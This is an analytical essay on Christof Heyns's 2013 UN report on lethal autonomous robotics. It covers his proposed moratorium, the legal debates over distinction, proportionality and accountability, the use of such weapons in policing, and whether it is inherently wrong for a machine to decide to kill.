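# Christof Heyns's 2013 UN report on lethal autonomous robotics

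## What was the report, and what did it ask for?

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, an independent United Nations expert, published a 22-page report on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human making each decision to fire. He called them lethal autonomous robotics, or LARs. They are now usually called autonomous weapons, though campaigners against them prefer "killer robots". Heyns asked every government to suspend the testing, production and use of these weapons until states had agreed on a framework for them, and he questioned whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person. His report was not binding, but it put the subject before a body of governments, and diplomats in Geneva still argue over it.

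Heyns was a professor of human rights law at the University of Pretoria in South Africa. He was also the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, a post concerned with unlawful killings, especially by states. The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, appoints Special Rapporteurs to follow one subject each, and they work unpaid. Heyns (2013) began *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* with an account of his year. He had written to governments and collected their replies, issued statements on death penalty cases in countries including Iran and the United States, and visited Turkey. He encouraged Pakistan and Sri Lanka to accept his requests to visit, which they had not yet done. A Special Rapporteur cannot enter a country uninvited or order a state to do anything, but does get a regular hearing before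 the Council. Heyns used his 2013 hearing to discuss lethal autonomous robots, which he said had not yet been deployed.

Drones were a large part of the reason for that choice. The United States was using remotely piloted aircraft to kill suspected terrorists, sometimes in countries where it was doubtful that any armed conflict existed, and Heyns was due to report on armed drones to the UN General Assembly later the same year. In paragraph 29, he recalled that armed forces at first used both aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and ruled out attacks because of the consequences they foresaw, but later abandoned that restraint. He was therefore not reassured when governments able to build LARs said they had no present plan to use them. He expected states to want LARs for targeted killing in particular, since a machine that needs no radio link can strike where a remote pilot cannot.

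Whether such a killing is lawful depends on two bodies of law. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It lets soldiers kill enemy fighters, but they must distinguish civilians from lawful targets and attack only lawful targets (the rule of distinction). They also may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage (the rule of proportionality). International human rights law protects individuals against states at all times, and outside armed conflict it is much stricter than humanitarian law. A police officer, for example, may not shoot someone merely for belonging to the enemy side. Much of the drone dispute was about which law applied where. In paragraph 83, Heyns warned against treating the whole world as one perpetual battlefield, and he thought LARs could make this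 problem worse.

### What came before it

Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, had already examined lethal robots in a 2010 UN report (A/65/321) and asked for an expert group to consider whether they could comply with international human rights and humanitarian law. In paragraph 35 of his own report, Heyns repeated that request and added the call for a moratorium.

Two documents from November 2012 shaped the debate Heyns was joining. On 19 November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning the development and use of fully autonomous weapons before anyone had them. Anderson and Waxman (2012) described the proposal and disagreed with it in *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2012), its policy on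 autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and certain kinds need approval from senior officials. One aim was to limit "unintended engagements", a Pentagon term quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy*, meaning force that hits people or things the operators did not intend to hit. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), no other country had made such a detailed policy public.

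### Which weapons he meant

Heyns adopted a common definition of LARs as robotic weapons that, after somebody has switched them on, "can select and engage targets" with no further action by a human. The Pentagon and Human Rights Watch both used similar wording, so the opposing sides were discussing the same kind of weapon.

The definition depends on the human's role in the decision to fire, which Heyns discussed in paragraphs 39 to 41. With an armed drone, a human is "in the loop" and takes each decision to use force. A human "on the loop" watches the machine and can override it. With a LAR, humans are "out of the loop" and do neither, though they remain part of what he called the "wider loop" because somebody still programmes the goals and decides to activate the weapon. Heyns doubted that a human on the loop would have much control in practice, since a computer may decide in nanoseconds,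 using data that the supervisor has no practical way to see. He counted weapons that a supervisor has no time to override as LARs.

Heyns also distinguished autonomous machines from automatic ones. An automatic machine, such as a household appliance, works in orderly surroundings that its makers can predict. An autonomous weapon works in open surroundings where conditions change, so its behaviour may surprise the people who deployed it, especially when it meets other autonomous machines. He added in paragraph 43 that "autonomous" does not imply anything like free will or moral agency.

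Paragraph 45 is a list of six systems with some degree of autonomy. Heyns described them as in use, although two were prototypes.

| System | What it could do, as Heyns described it | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx (United States) | Detects, tracks and engages missiles and aircraft that threaten a warship | None needed for the single shot |
| C-RAM (United States) | Destroys incoming rockets, artillery and mortar rounds | None needed for the single shot |
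| Harpy (Israel) | Detects, attacks and destroys radar transmitters | Launches it |
| Taranis (United Kingdom) | Prototype combat drone that searches for, identifies and locates enemies | Authorises an attack, though the drone can defend itself against aircraft |
| X-47B (United States) | Prototype naval drone that navigates, takes off from carriers and lands on them | Heyns mentioned no autonomous use of weapons |
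| Samsung sentry (South Korea) | Detects targets in the demilitarised zone by infrared | Operates it, but it has an "automatic mode" |

Read literally, the definition already covers some of these systems. Phalanx and Harpy pick a target and attack it without further human action. The American Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems do the same in their automatic modes. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator supervises it and can stop it. Yet in the same paragraph Heyns wrote that nobody had deployed robots with "full lethal autonomy".

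He did not explain the word "full". Perhaps he would have called Phalanx automatic, since little besides a missile approaches a ship that fast. Harpy is harder to exclude on those grounds, because it searches for radars in an unstructured environment. Or he may have meant weapons that aim at people rather than at missiles and equipment. That distinction would be sensible, but it is not in the definition, and radar stations have crews. The loose definition matters because he went on to ask for a moratorium. If that had covered the use of every weapon that fits the definition, navies would have had to switch off missile defences they had relied on for decades, and nothing in the text suggests that Heyns wanted that.

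Heyns offered the definition only as "a starting point", and states still have not agreed on one in international forums, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* makes the same complaint about the American debate. Some now want the term to cover more. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that assigns targets to a fleet of drones is an autonomous weapon because it can select and engage targets in the sense the Pentagon's definition requires.

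### The recommendations

In paragraph 113, the report's main request, Heyns wanted the Human Rights Council to ask every state to announce and carry out its own moratorium. It would cover "at least" the testing, production and assembly of these weapons, as well as their transfer, acquisition, deployment and use. The moratorium would be a suspension rather than a permanent ban, lasting until states had agreed on an international framework for the weapons. Each state would impose it on itself, without a treaty or inspectors. Paragraph 118 makes the same request to states directly, though it mistakenly cites paragraph 114 for the details instead of 113.

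Research and development are not on that list, and the omission looks deliberate, because in paragraph 103 Heyns put them second among the activities that arms control agreements typically restrict. Paragraph 49 helps to explain why he left them out. He considered the free pursuit of science "a powerful disincentive" to regulating them, and had just pointed out that the same robot can defuse a bomb or carry a weapon. He was still uneasy, and went on to warn that "technology creep" could lead somewhere dangerous almost without anyone noticing. The words "at least" leave a state free to go further.

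Press accounts still often said he had called for a halt to development. That wording came from the UN's own press release of 30 May 2013, reprinted in *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots* (Wittes, 2013). The release's first paragraph announced a call for a global pause in "development and deployment", which was wider than the report's actual demand. A few paragraphs later, the press office quoted the list from the report but dropped "at least" and "testing", which made the demand narrower than it was.

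Even in the correct version, the boundary is awkward because engineers cannot take a weapon very far without testing it. A strict reading would stop most development at the prototype. The ban on testing is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 109, where Heyns put the onus on those who wish to deploy LARs to show that specific uses should be permitted, and asked for "considerable proof". Much of that proof could only come from tests. He may have meant "testing" to cover only field trials of complete weapons, not laboratory work on their parts, but he did not define the term.

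Heyns's second major request, in paragraph 114, was for the High Commissioner for Human Rights, the head of the UN's human rights office, to convene a High Level Panel of experts in law, robotics, computer science, military operations, diplomacy, conflict management, ethics and philosophy. The panel was to take stock of the technology, judge whether existing law was adequate, propose a framework and publish within a year. Heyns thus left the content of the future rules to the panel. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch had helped to found, wrote in its synopsis, *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), that Heyns had found new international law to be urgently needed. But in paragraph 29 he wrote only that *if* the legal framework has to be reinforced, states must do it while they still can.

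Heyns also called for more openness about weapons reviews. Under article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use. States do this in private, and the system relies on their good faith. The United States never joined the protocol but has had formal reviews since 1947. Heyns accepted that nobody could oblige states to disclose their findings, but in paragraph 120 he asked them to disclose at least their review procedures, including how they test robotic systems. In his remaining, milder recommendations, he asked states to commit themselves to both bodies of law in all work on robotic weapons and to join the international discussion. He also asked developers to write codes of conduct, and campaigners and the Red Cross to raise awareness and support the panel.

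### The case for pausing, and the reply

Heyns drew his main argument for acting early from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people know too little about its risks to decide how to control it. By the time the risks are clear, the technology is widespread and powerful interests depend on it. An arms race makes this problem worse, and so do forecasts, because a government that expects LARs to matter will invest in them and so help make the forecast true. A pause is a reasonable response, provided somebody uses the time to learn more, which was the panel's purpose. Ordinarily, a state may field a new weapon unless its own review finds the weapon unlawful. Heyns wanted to reverse that presumption for LARs during the pause, partly because he doubted that anyone could fairly answer for a machine's unlawful killings and that a machine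 should have the power to kill at all.

Heyns recognized that this presumption had a drawback. In paragraph 31 he fairly stated the opposing view that if these weapons could make war more humane, rejecting them outright might itself be a failure to protect life.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, pressed this point harder. Six months earlier, they had written that nobody could know what targeting technology would be capable of in a generation, and that a treaty should not prejudge it. Heyns had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Their reply to him, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, appeared on Lawfare in May 2013. They granted that he had presented the other side better than most supporters of a ban, and they agreed "entirely" that states should regulate autonomous weapons. But they wanted each state to regulate them domestically, and to develop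 shared interpretations and good practice by talking to other states. In their view, the law of war already supplied a robust baseline, and the states building the technology were more likely to respect standards they had worked out among themselves than anything from the UN's human rights bodies.

They also argued that a moratorium has many of the same difficulties as a ban. It requires deciding when a weapon stops being highly automated and becomes autonomous, which is hard in practice even with a good formal definition. They predicted that it would attract the states with the least invested in such weapons, and that the states that most need restraining would defect.

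The objection about definitions is a good one, as Phalanx and Harpy show, and Heyns partly conceded it in paragraph 48, where he wrote that bright lines are difficult to find. But it also applies to national regulation, because a ministry that sends autonomous weapons to senior officials for special review has to decide which weapons count as autonomous. The point about defection is harder to answer, because Heyns proposed no way to check compliance and no end date. The suspension would lift only when states had agreed on a framework, so a government signing up could not know whether it would last one year or twenty, which makes the moratorium look much like a ban.

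The two sides are surprisingly close on the American directive. It is very nearly what Anderson and Waxman recommended, and Heyns praised it in paragraph 108 as "a form of moratorium" that might help win support for other moratoriums. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch (2013) made a similar point to the US ambassador to the Council, writing that Heyns was in effect urging all states to take steps like those the United States was already taking.

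Both of them were too generous. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects a serving American colonel on this point. The directive sets conditions for approval, which is different from a suspension. In partial support of Heyns's phrase, the procedure may have worked like a suspension for a while, since an article in Lawfare reports that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review as of 2019. But that could equally mean that nobody had yet wanted a weapon that needed the review. Wareham, who had called the directive a "policy of self-restraint" in 2013, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the revised version is "not a policy of self-restraint".

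The disagreement was over whether states should stop or carry on under review while they talked, and over who should lead the talks. The directive's later history bears on both questions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text in January 2023. Three years later a Pentagon memo on AI apparently dropped the requirement about human judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and, as CSIS notes, ordered a review every year after that. In the week the deadline ran out, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* still described the new text as forthcoming. A rule that one government can rewrite this often is a weak restraint on that government, which supports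 Heyns's call for an international framework. It gives much less support to his interim measure, because a state can just as easily revoke a moratorium it declares for itself.

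## Could such weapons obey the law, and who would answer for their errors?

Several of Heyns's reasons for asking states to impose a moratorium on themselves depend on facts about machines, armies and courts. Robots might be unable to obey the law of war, and courts might find nobody to hold responsible when a robot broke it. Governments that could fight without losing soldiers might fight more often. He treated none of this as settled, and he conceded more to the other side than campaigners for a ban usually do.

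Heyns accepted in paragraph 54 that LARs would typically not act out of revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear. They would not torture anyone unless programmed to, and they do not rape. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is dangerous may fire at once to survive, whereas a robot can move closer and "shoot second". Future robots might disarm or immobilise people instead of killing them, and they could keep a digital record of their actions, which armies seldom have for soldiers. If LARs ever complied with humanitarian law better than soldiers do, commanders might have a duty to use them. Some human rights groups have similarly argued that an army with "smart" bombs should use them instead of cruder ones.

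### The case for the weapons

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had tried to work out in detail how a robot might obey the law. His "ethical governor" is software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. It first checks whether the robot's certainty about the target's identity meets a threshold that humans set before the mission. It then checks the attack against a list of prohibitions, such as the one on damaging cultural landmarks, and blocks it if any applies. Even a permitted attack goes ahead only if the rules for that mission require it. Last, the software looks for the firing position that would cause the least destruction, switches to a less powerful weapon if the harm would still be too great relative to the target's importance, and blocks the attack if no weapon is suitable.

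Arkin's team built a prototype of the governor and ran it in simulation. Its logic is clear enough, but it depends on two disputed assumptions: that the robot can tell a fighter from a civilian, and that the military importance of the target is already known.

Two months before Heyns's report appeared, Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, argued that autonomous weapons could be lawful. His paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), responded to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, which he accused of confusing unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. Iraq's Scud missiles, for example, were too inaccurate to fire at cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in the open desert. By the same reasoning, even an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians may be lawful, because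 a commander could send it against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes.

Schmitt also doubted that a human in the loop makes civilians much safer. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots mistook two American helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones, even after a close pass to look at them, and shot them down. These cases are good reasons not to idealise human judgement, but they do not show that a machine would have held its fire, since a machine that reads an altitude correctly may still fail to recognise an airliner.

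### Telling fighters from civilians

The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and Heyns doubted that a robot could recognise them. He also saw a problem in insurgencies and urban wars, where fighters often wear no uniform. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, so whether it is lawful to shoot somebody may depend on what they are doing and why. For example, a man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or mending a drain.

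The law allows attackers some doubt, but, as Schmitt explains, they must treat a person as a civilian if that doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. A machine could instead calculate the probability that someone is a lawful target, lowering it if its sensors recognised a child and raising it if they detected a weapon. Somebody would still have to choose the probability at which the machine may fire. Schmitt concedes that this is the harder problem, because soldiers may accept more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet district. The choice is also a moral one, although it looks technical. At a threshold of, say, 95 per cent, one in twenty of the people who only just met it would be a civilian, even if the machine's estimates were accurate.

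In paragraph 74, Heyns imagined a weapon used only to return fire on a traditional battlefield. Anyone who shoots at it has shown that they are fighting, and there are probably few civilians nearby. He then imagined a machine that must tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes. This is harder because the most obvious clue, the metal, makes the civilian look like the combatant. Heyns concluded that LARs could comply with the law in some cases but not in others.

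A later test lends some support to the second example. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, warns that a weapon might mistake a shiny cane for a gun. It also describes a researcher's test of an AI model that an autonomous weapon could use. The model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it predicted that wheelchairs would go forwards, and more data only increased its confidence. One test of one model cannot show how common such errors are, but it shows that more data does not always correct them.

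Human Rights Watch went much further, calling it implausible that machines could ever make these judgements well enough. That claim is open to the objection about unpredictable technology that Anderson and Waxman repeated in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017).

Heyns's answer of "sometimes" makes a general ban harder to justify. If a weapon has some lawful uses, the rule of distinction can forbid its unlawful uses but not the weapon itself. Crootof (2015), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality*, concluded that the real question was how best to regulate the use of such weapons. *Losing Humanity* had argued that they should all be prohibited because they could not comply. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of this kind still misunderstand the rule and define the weapons too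 broadly.

But Schmitt conceded more than his tone suggests. He accepted that an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell civilians from combatants. A weapon that cannot tell them apart but is meant for empty places must have some limit, such as its range, that keeps it there. The law of war therefore already supports a fairly strict rule of keeping LARs away from civilians until somebody shows that the weapons can recognise them. Heyns's demand for proof before deployment is much the same.

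### Weighing civilian harm

Even an attack on a lawful target must satisfy the rule of proportionality, which is hard to apply because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. The value of a target also changes as a war goes on. In Schmitt's example, an attack on an enemy command post that will probably kill five civilians brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, so the same five deaths might be acceptable at first but excessive later.

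Armed forces already had a method for predicting civilian casualties from factors such as a weapon's precision, its blast and the construction of nearby buildings, and Schmitt was confident that an autonomous weapon could do something similar. He thought machines were unlikely to judge military advantage well in the near future, so he suggested that humans set in advance a very conservative maximum level of civilian harm for each kind of target, such as a tank. The machine could then adjust that limit by rule, for instance raising it if it found a concentration of tanks.

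Heyns mentioned a similar division of labour, in which commanders would judge proportionality, at least at first, and leave other tasks to the machine. This seems workable as long as the commander's judgement stays current. A limit set an hour before an attack on known tanks is probably still right when the weapon arrives, but if the weapon circles for days, the limit may date from a different stage of the battle. The proportionality rule therefore supports restricting how long and how far these weapons may roam more than it supports banning them.

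The rule Schmitt emphasized most was one that *Losing Humanity* had not discussed. Attackers must choose the available means that will do the least harm to civilians, provided they lose no military advantage. An army could not lawfully send an autonomous weapon if a human-operated one would do the job as well with less harm and without serious risk to the operator. The same rule could require the use of LARs if they turned out to do less harm. To apply it, a commander would need to know how humans and machines compare in the conditions at hand, and in 2013 nobody had that data.

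### What recent wars have added

There is still little data from the battlefield. Human Rights Watch, which has no motive to play the problem down, wrote in *Sweden Should Oppose Killer Robots* (2025) that humans still make the final decisions on specific attacks. It reported that new weapons with some autonomy were being developed for use in Ukraine. It also cited an older UN report, which said that loitering munitions, which stay in the air until they find a target, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" fighters in Libya. The Libyan case proves little, because "remotely" leaves open whether a person was choosing the targets.

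Software that advises people is better documented. The Israeli military used systems called Gospel and Lavender to inform its targeting in Gaza, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) described the military adoption of AI as a global phenomenon. Such software is not an autonomous weapon, because a person must still act before anything fires. Human Rights Watch's 2025 report with the Harvard clinic made this distinction but pointed out that an autonomous weapon would use much the same processes to find its targets. Some of the tools rely on mobile phones, but phone mast data can't give an exact position or show for certain who has the phone. Others search a population for people who share characteristics with known targets. If these methods misidentify people, a governor like Arkin's would not catch the error, because it would rely on the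 wrong identification.

Heyns's warning in paragraph 41 about supervision in name only also applies to this software, since an officer may approve a program's list of targets without the time or evidence to question it. But if that officer does nothing, no attack takes place, whereas a weapon with a human on the loop fires unless somebody stops it. That safeguard helps only if officers sometimes refuse. Figures on how often they refuse, and how long they spend on each target, would be better evidence of human control than the name of the system.

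### Who would answer for a mistake?

A soldier who deliberately kills a man who is surrendering can be tried for a war crime. If a LAR killed him, punishing it would make no sense because a robot has no moral agency, and Heyns feared that none of the many people who had designed, sold, ordered and launched it would be held responsible.

A military court would first consider whether the commander was responsible. Commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Heyns questioned whether a commander could understand a LAR's complex programming well enough to foresee what it would do. Human Rights Watch later pointed out that the duty to punish makes no sense when the subordinate is a machine.

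Programmers and manufacturers are also doubtful candidates for responsibility, because so many people contribute to a LAR that probably none of them understands how all its parts interact. Heyns considered civil claims under product liability law, but courts had hardly tested it on robots, and victims would have to sue in a foreign country, often without the money to do so. American courts generally do not hold defence contractors liable for such harm. According to Human Rights Watch, contractors can escape liability for design defects if the government approved the specifications and they disclosed known dangers, and a separate exception covers combat.

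A state could still answer for a LAR's errors by paying compensation, even when no individual is at fault. Heyns thought the law might have to rely more on state responsibility, except where armed groups use LARs. But compensation from public funds does not punish any individual, and human rights law also obliges states to prosecute individuals for the gravest violations, so compensation would not always be enough.

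Schmitt thought the worry that no one would be responsible for what these weapons do rested on a false premise, because humans still program them and send them out. Anyone who programs one to commit war crimes is responsible for those crimes. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a place full of them has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and a superior who ordered it, or knew and did nothing, is guilty too.

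That deals with recklessness, which is probably the likelier problem, but not with a well-tested weapon that careful people use and that still kills the surrendering man for reasons nobody foresaw. The law already accepts that some civilian deaths are not crimes. In another of Schmitt's examples, an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but causes fifteen has not broken the rule of proportionality if five was acceptable. With LARs, though, an act that would be a crime if a soldier did it on purpose could become an accident. This leaves an accountability gap, but a much narrower one than the "impunity for all LAR use" that Heyns feared in paragraph 80.

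In paragraph 81 Heyns suggested ways to close the gap in responsibility. States could permit LARs only if someone had accepted responsibility in advance. They could require recording devices and a compulsory review of the footage after every lethal use, whoever had been killed. They could also split responsibility among those who might bear it, or amend the rules on command responsibility. Part of this was already in development. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) had presented a prototype of software that advises on responsibility before a mission.

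These suggestions fit badly with Heyns's summary. He wrote there that LARs may be unacceptable because "no adequate system of legal accountability can be devised", but in paragraph 81 he was devising such a system. His argument in paragraph 80 is more careful and more worth defending, because he condemns the weapons only if every candidate for responsibility proves unsuitable.

These remedies have limits. An officer who signs for a weapon in advance can fairly lose a command or pay damages when it goes wrong, but criminal guilt normally requires fault, which signing alone does not establish. If ten people share the responsibility, each may feel too little of it to take more care. Recording is the most promising idea, but footage shows what a weapon did more readily than why. Human Rights Watch noted in 2025 that nobody can yet document the steps by which a deep learning system reaches a decision.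 Together, the remedies could give a victim's family the facts, some money and a trial for anyone who was careless. There would not be a culprit in every case, but that is also true of wars that humans fight.

### Would cheaper wars mean more wars?

A weapon that always obeyed the law could still lead to more deaths by making war easier to start. In paragraph 57, Heyns counted people's aversion to dying, losing relatives and killing among the main restraints on governments. If machines took the risks, the public might lose interest and leave officials to treat the decision to fight as a financial or diplomatic question. In paragraph 61, he added that total deaths could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people, though he gave no figures.

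| Invented example | With soldiers | With LARs |
|---|---|---|
| Wars in ten years | 2 | 5 |
| Deaths in each war | 1,000 | 600 |
| Total deaths | 2,000 | 3,000 |

In this example, LARs cut the deaths in each war by 40 per cent, but total deaths rise by half because there are more wars. In general, if deaths per war fall by a fraction *r*, total deaths rise when the number of wars grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *r*), which is about 1.7 for a 40 per cent cut.

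Nobody knows the real numbers, and the experience with drones is ambiguous. In his September 2013 report on drones, included in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a collection of extracts from UN reports, Heyns argued that drones may lower the social barriers to using force because the side that has them suffers few or no casualties. But he also observed that the number of drone strikes seemed to have declined, so the barriers cannot depend on casualties alone.

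Critics reply that accepting the argument would mean condemning any technology that makes war less bloody, including precision bombing from high altitude. Heyns answered in paragraph 60 that reducing a side's risk is different from removing it, and that fighting without any risk may be one-sided killing rather than war. This does not really answer the objection, which was about the number of deaths, not whether the killing counts as war. Schmitt pointed out that humanitarian law does not require attackers to expose themselves to danger.

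Heyns had a better reply in paragraph 58. Governments may present unmanned weapons as a cheaper alternative to sending troops, but if the public would never have supported sending troops, the true alternative was to use no force. He also feared that an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at might attack the other side's civilians instead. Both points are serious, but they apply to remotely piloted drones almost as much as to LARs. They are reasons for restraint in using any unmanned weapon, and have little bearing on whether a person or a machine should choose the target.

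### Policing and repression

The legal case for LARs is weakest away from war. In paragraph 84 Heyns warned that states could use them to suppress demonstrations, terrorise the population or fight "wars" against drugs. A ruler who wants protesters shot needs soldiers to do it, and they sometimes refuse, whereas robots "do not question their commanders". *Losing Humanity* made a similar argument, and Schmitt replied that human emotions had also led to horrors in Rwanda and the Balkans. He was right about that, but the willingness of some people to commit atrocities does not lessen the concern about machines that would never refuse.

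Police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, and they should try persuasion and negotiation first. Human Rights Watch doubted that an autonomous weapon could talk somebody out of a standoff. Crowds are harder still, because they can include both peaceful and violent people, and a peaceful protester may wear a gas mask or carry a mock weapon. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2020 that fully autonomous weapons "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". Human Rights Watch also said that the mere existence of such weapons could frighten people away from protests.

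A robot can hold its fire until it is shot at, which also counts against arming it for police work. It has no life of its own to defend, so it would need to kill only to protect someone else. In such cases, for example when a gunman is firing into a crowd, a human officer could often give the order to fire by remote control.

Heyns (2016), in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, took a firmer line on policing than he had in 2013, concluding that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement. He accepted automation under meaningful human control, because it can extend what a person is able to do, but he wanted higher standards of responsibility for the use of force in return. The same year he told the UN General Assembly that other UN bodies did not play the Human Rights Council's role in domestic policing. He warned that if the Council ignored the use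 of these weapons in policing, it would leave "a clear protection gap".

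## Is it wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill?

In paragraph 92, Heyns assumed for the sake of argument that LARs could obey the law of war and, on average, save lives. He then asked whether it might still be "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill". Until then he had mostly been concerned with civilians, but this question also covers enemy fighters. Even though soldiers may lawfully kill them, it could be wrong to let a machine decide to do so.

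Heyns wrote in paragraph 93 that if it is unacceptable in principle for machines to decide to kill, "no other consideration can justify the deployment of LARs", however competent they are. In paragraph 94 he dropped the condition and wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not have life and death powers over humans.

Together the two paragraphs imply a permanent ban, which is more than Heyns asked for. They also conflict with his demand for proof before deployment, because on this view no proof could be enough. He probably held the stricter view himself but did not want to settle the matter before his proposed panel had met. Four years later, Heyns (2017) thought the debate had advanced far enough for a firm view, and argued in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* that states should not allow fully autonomous weapons even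 if they aim better than people.

### Somebody has to decide

Heyns's main argument in 2013 was that a human being "somewhere" must make the decision to use lethal force and take responsibility for each death. Otherwise there might be no one morally or legally responsible. He noted that people let machines judge whether a ball was out, but not whether a defendant is guilty. He also credited the founding of the United Nations to leaders who had personally made the central decisions of the world wars and had learned from the devastation. This history supports his argument only weakly, because the leaders who lived through the first war did not prevent the second, and nuclear weapons may explain much of the long peace between the great powers since 1945.

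Heyns's "wider loop", in paragraph 40, suggests an objection. If a human somewhere must decide, the officer who switches the weapon on seems to qualify. Heller (2023), a professor of international law in Copenhagen, pressed this point in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argued that autonomous weapons do not decide anything, because they carry out targeting rules people give them. In his view, when one kills, a human has decided to kill and may well feel the weight of that decision.

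Heyns answered in 2017 that whoever programmes or activates the weapon decides too early, "in advance, in the abstract, and based on hypothetical scenarios". He compared this to a mandatory death penalty, which is widely seen as violating the right to life because the legislature condemns a whole category of people and no judge can consider the individual case.

The comparison does not fit war very well. Unlike a court judging defendants, a soldier need not consider each enemy individually, and Heyns accepted in the same article that commanders may target whole categories of people by their status. Another of his precedents fits even worse, because it concerned a decision that a human would have made during the emergency itself. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister authorise shooting down a hijacked airliner, partly because the law violated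 the passengers' dignity.

Older weapons are another difficulty, because many also kill without anyone deliberating over each victim. Heller's examples include the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s. A helicopter crew can fire it after a sonar contact, and it then seeks out any submarine in range. The Cold War CAPTOR mine detected submarines by sound and fired a torpedo at any that sounded Soviet. Infantry practise "reconnaissance by fire", shooting at a suspected position to see whether anyone moves or shoots back. According to Heller, armies have used such methods for decades without ethical objection.

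Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, replied that a soldier who fires blind still understands what it means to kill a person. That is true, but the officer who activates a LAR understands this too. Their better reply is that the weapons that worry critics use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of criteria, and with much more autonomy, than a torpedo does. The difference is then one of degree, and depends on how many kinds of target the weapon may attack, over how large an area and for how long. A commander who sends a machine to hunt armed men across a province for a week knows very little about the deaths it will cause, whereas a crew that drops a torpedo on a sonar contact knows roughly what it will hit.

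Heyns himself came close to this position. In 2017 he wrote that a person need not decide on every release of force, as long as people keep "meaningful human control" over the attack. He imagined a weapon that enters a building, finds one enemy commander and kills only him, whereas a bomb would also kill the civilians inside. He thought this could be acceptable because a person had chosen the target, the space was confined and the weapon would attack soon after being activated.

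### Does the law already forbid it?

In paragraph 90 Heyns reported an argument by the philosopher Peter Asaro that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human to make the decision to use lethal force and forbids delegating it to an automated process. By this argument, any killing without such a decision is arbitrary, and human rights law forbids arbitrary killing. In 2017 Heyns adopted the argument and added that people have no authority to kill without applying their minds, and cannot delegate a power they do not have.

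The premise is poorly supported. Heyns's evidence in 2013 included a rule in the fourth Hague Convention that combatants must be "commanded by a person", but LARs sent out by an officer would meet that requirement. The diplomats who wrote the older treaties no doubt assumed that humans would do the fighting, but they did not thereby prohibit alternatives they had no reason to consider.

The word "arbitrary" does not help the argument either. Heyns explained in 2017 that whether a killing in combat is arbitrary depends on humanitarian law. If a LAR obeys all the known rules, its killings are arbitrary only if there is also an unwritten rule that a human must decide, which is what Asaro needed to prove. Some would say that a computer is the least arbitrary decision-maker of all. Heyns replied that war is too varied for a computer's consistency to do justice to each case, and that consistency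 is not a virtue in itself, since genocide is consistent too. But his reply is a reason to expect bad decisions from machines, and he had agreed to assume that their decisions were good.

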